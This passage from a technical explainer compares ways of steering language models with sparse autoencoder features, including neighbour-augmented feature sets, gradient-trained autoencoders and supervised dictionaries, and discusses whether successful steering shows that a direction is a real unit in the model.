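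The three researchers argue that this ranking can miss useful features because autoencoders tend to split one concept across several similar features. If one of five features for insults is often active, it will rank high, while the other four may rank too low to be included. Their method goes down the ranking and, for each feature it keeps, adds others with similar directions. It multiplies each added feature's average activation by its cosine similarity to the nearest feature already chosen. An added feature with an average activation of 10 and a similarity of 0.4 would contribute 4 times its direction.

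The table shows the percentage of steering attempts that succeeded in Llama-2-7B. The tasks were handling conflicts between a prompt and the model's own knowledge, controlling sentiment, and avoiding toxic language.

| Method | Knowledge conflicts | Sentiment | Detoxification |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 38.14 | 38.16 | 62.79 |
| Difference in means, without an autoencoder | 63.61 | 44.95 | 67.94 |
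| Linear probe | 65.38 | 47.56 | 71.40 |
| Features with the largest activation differences | 68.49 | 59.67 | 80.80 |
| The same method with neighbours | 68.57 | 62.69 | 85.30 |

The increase from 80.80 to 85.30 is the largest in the Llama results. The results table lists it under the difference in average activation, but the paper's text attributes it to a different ranking method, SpARE. Most other improvements were between 0 and 3 points. In the larger Gemma-3-12B, adding neighbours helped in 11 of 12 comparisons, by at most 2.75 points. Fluency hardly changed.

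Neighbours did better than random extra features. In a separate detoxification test with Gemma-2-2B, steering succeeded in 70.22 percent of cases with the neighbours, 66.97 percent with random features from the same pool in their place, and 68.57 percent with the ordinary ranking by activation difference.

These results look much better for autoencoders than AxBench's do. Sets of features beat the difference in means on all three tasks in Llama-2-7B, though the difference in means did slightly better than all of them on knowledge conflicts in Gemma-2-2B. But AxBench tests whether a single labelled feature can produce its concept, whereas Liu and colleagues use labelled texts to build a direction and then restrict it to certain features. The autoencoder may help mainly by filtering out parts of the difference in means that are unrelated to the task.

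The method also selects features without measuring their effect on the output. It uses activation statistics and the similarity of directions, and the researchers measure the effect only after building the combined direction. Some of its choices are hard to explain. For detoxification, the description of one of the five highest-ranked features is about medical test results, and that of its nearest neighbour is about punctuation that marks a pause. Such features may have a useful effect that their descriptions miss, or the combined direction may work despite including them.

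### Training features to matter to the output

Another approach is to change the autoencoder itself. An ordinary autoencoder is trained to rebuild the stream vector, so it tends to keep large components even if nothing later in the model depends on them, and it may leave out a small component that strongly affects the next token.

Olmo, Wilson and colleagues (2024), in *Features that Make a Difference*, addressed this by giving the autoencoder information about gradients. They started from the TopK design, which keeps the $k$ largest activations, and made the choice also depend on how sensitive the model's later computation is to each feature. The reason is that, for small changes, feature $i$ affects any quantity $q$ computed from the output by about

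$$\Delta q \approx a_i\,(v_i \cdot g),$$

where $g$ is the gradient of $q$ with respect to the stream vector. If one feature has activation 6 and a dot product of 0.01 with the gradient, its estimated effect is 0.06. Another with activation 4 and a dot product of 0.5 has an estimated effect of 2. If there is room for only one, ordinary TopK keeps the first feature and a choice based on the estimated effect keeps the second.

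"Features that Make a Difference" trained gradient sparse autoencoders, which use gradients as well as activations to choose which features are active. At the same level of sparsity, their reconstructions preserved more of the original model's performance than those of ordinary sparse autoencoders. The paper also found evidence that their features were, on average, better for steering in arbitrary contexts. This suggests that ordinary features are weaker for steering partly because of what the autoencoder learns, which better labels alone wouldn't fix. However, the gradient only estimates the effect of small changes, so a feature with a large estimated effect can still behave unpredictably when used to steer strongly.

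Training an autoencoder with gradients also makes a feature's effect on the output weaker evidence about the model. Bricken and colleagues argued that a sensible effect is good evidence because ordinary autoencoder training doesn't use the output. Training with gradients favours features that affect the output, so generation features are easier to find, but finding them is less surprising.

### Features learned with and without labels

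AxBench compares features on concepts whose correct representation nobody knows. *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2024) uses a task where researchers already understood much of the computation. GPT-2 small has to complete sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the correct next word is "Mary". The relevant facts are the two names and their order.

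Because the researchers know these facts for every prompt, they can build a supervised dictionary, with one direction for each possible value of each fact. They can find the direction for "Mary is the recipient" by averaging the activations on all prompts where she is and subtracting the average over all prompts. To test it, they can remove this direction, add the one for "Anna" and check whether the model continues as if the prompt had named Anna as the recipient. They can then test an autoencoder in the same way, removing and adding its features instead of the supervised directions.

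The supervised dictionaries controlled the model very well. The autoencoders also found interpretable features for the task, but controlled the model less well. Makelov and colleagues observed two reasons an autoencoder might miss the right units. A slightly stronger concept could hide a weaker one that mattered to the answer, and a two-way distinction could split into many small features. A later workshop paper by Makelov reported that sparse autoencoders match supervised features for steering on this task, so the earlier shortfall doesn't seem to be inherent to autoencoders, at least on a task this narrow.

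Wu and colleagues extended supervised dictionaries to about 16,000 concepts for each Gemma model, as many features as some autoencoders have. Training a ReFT-r1 direction costs less than a cent per concept. The main limitation is that someone has to name each concept first, whereas an autoencoder can find features nobody thought to look for.

Wu and colleagues also trained a model to turn a written description of a concept into a ReFT-r1 direction, so that new concepts need no examples. On new descriptions at layer 20, the generated directions scored 0.415 in Gemma-2-2B and 0.466 in Gemma-2-9B. They did worse than directions trained on examples, but much better than the autoencoder features, which scored 0.151 and 0.191.

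Generated directions can also have coherent token lists. When Wu and colleagues entered the Chinese title of the *Tao Te Ching* and projected the resulting direction onto the vocabulary, the top ten tokens were all forms of "ethical", "moral" and "ethics". A coherent list and successful steering therefore don't show whether an autoencoder found a direction in the model or researchers generated it on request.

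### Good steering directions and real units

Suppose a model has separate features for freezers, kitchens and frozen food, and all three are normally active when it writes about putting ice cream away. The difference in mean activations between texts with and without freezers would probably contain some of each. This direction might steer better than the freezer feature alone, because it would add features that are normally active together. But it would be a mixture of units, and steering well wouldn't make it a better candidate for a unit than its three parts. This is a realistic possibility because Templeton and colleagues suspect that features are normally active in related groups.

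So the poor results for single features in AxBench don't show that the features are artificial. A real unit may reliably promote "freezer" and still fail to produce a fluent paragraph that mentions freezers and answers a question about tax. AxBench requires all of that from one direction with one label.

Good steering results also don't prove that the model itself uses a direction. Let $v$ be a direction that promotes "freezer", and let $z$ be a direction to which nothing later in the model responds. Ignoring the normalisation, adding $v + z$ has the same effect on the output as adding $v$. There are many such sums, and we can't use steering to find out which of them the model uses. Training a direction to produce a concept, as ReFT-r1 does, makes the problem worse, because the training rewards any direction that produces the concept, whether or not the model uses it.

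If steering with a direction works, the direction is a candidate generation feature, but this doesn't show that the model itself uses it as a unit. Showing that would take evidence from runs without steering, such as the effect of ablating the feature at its natural strength. None of the comparisons between steering methods includes such evidence.
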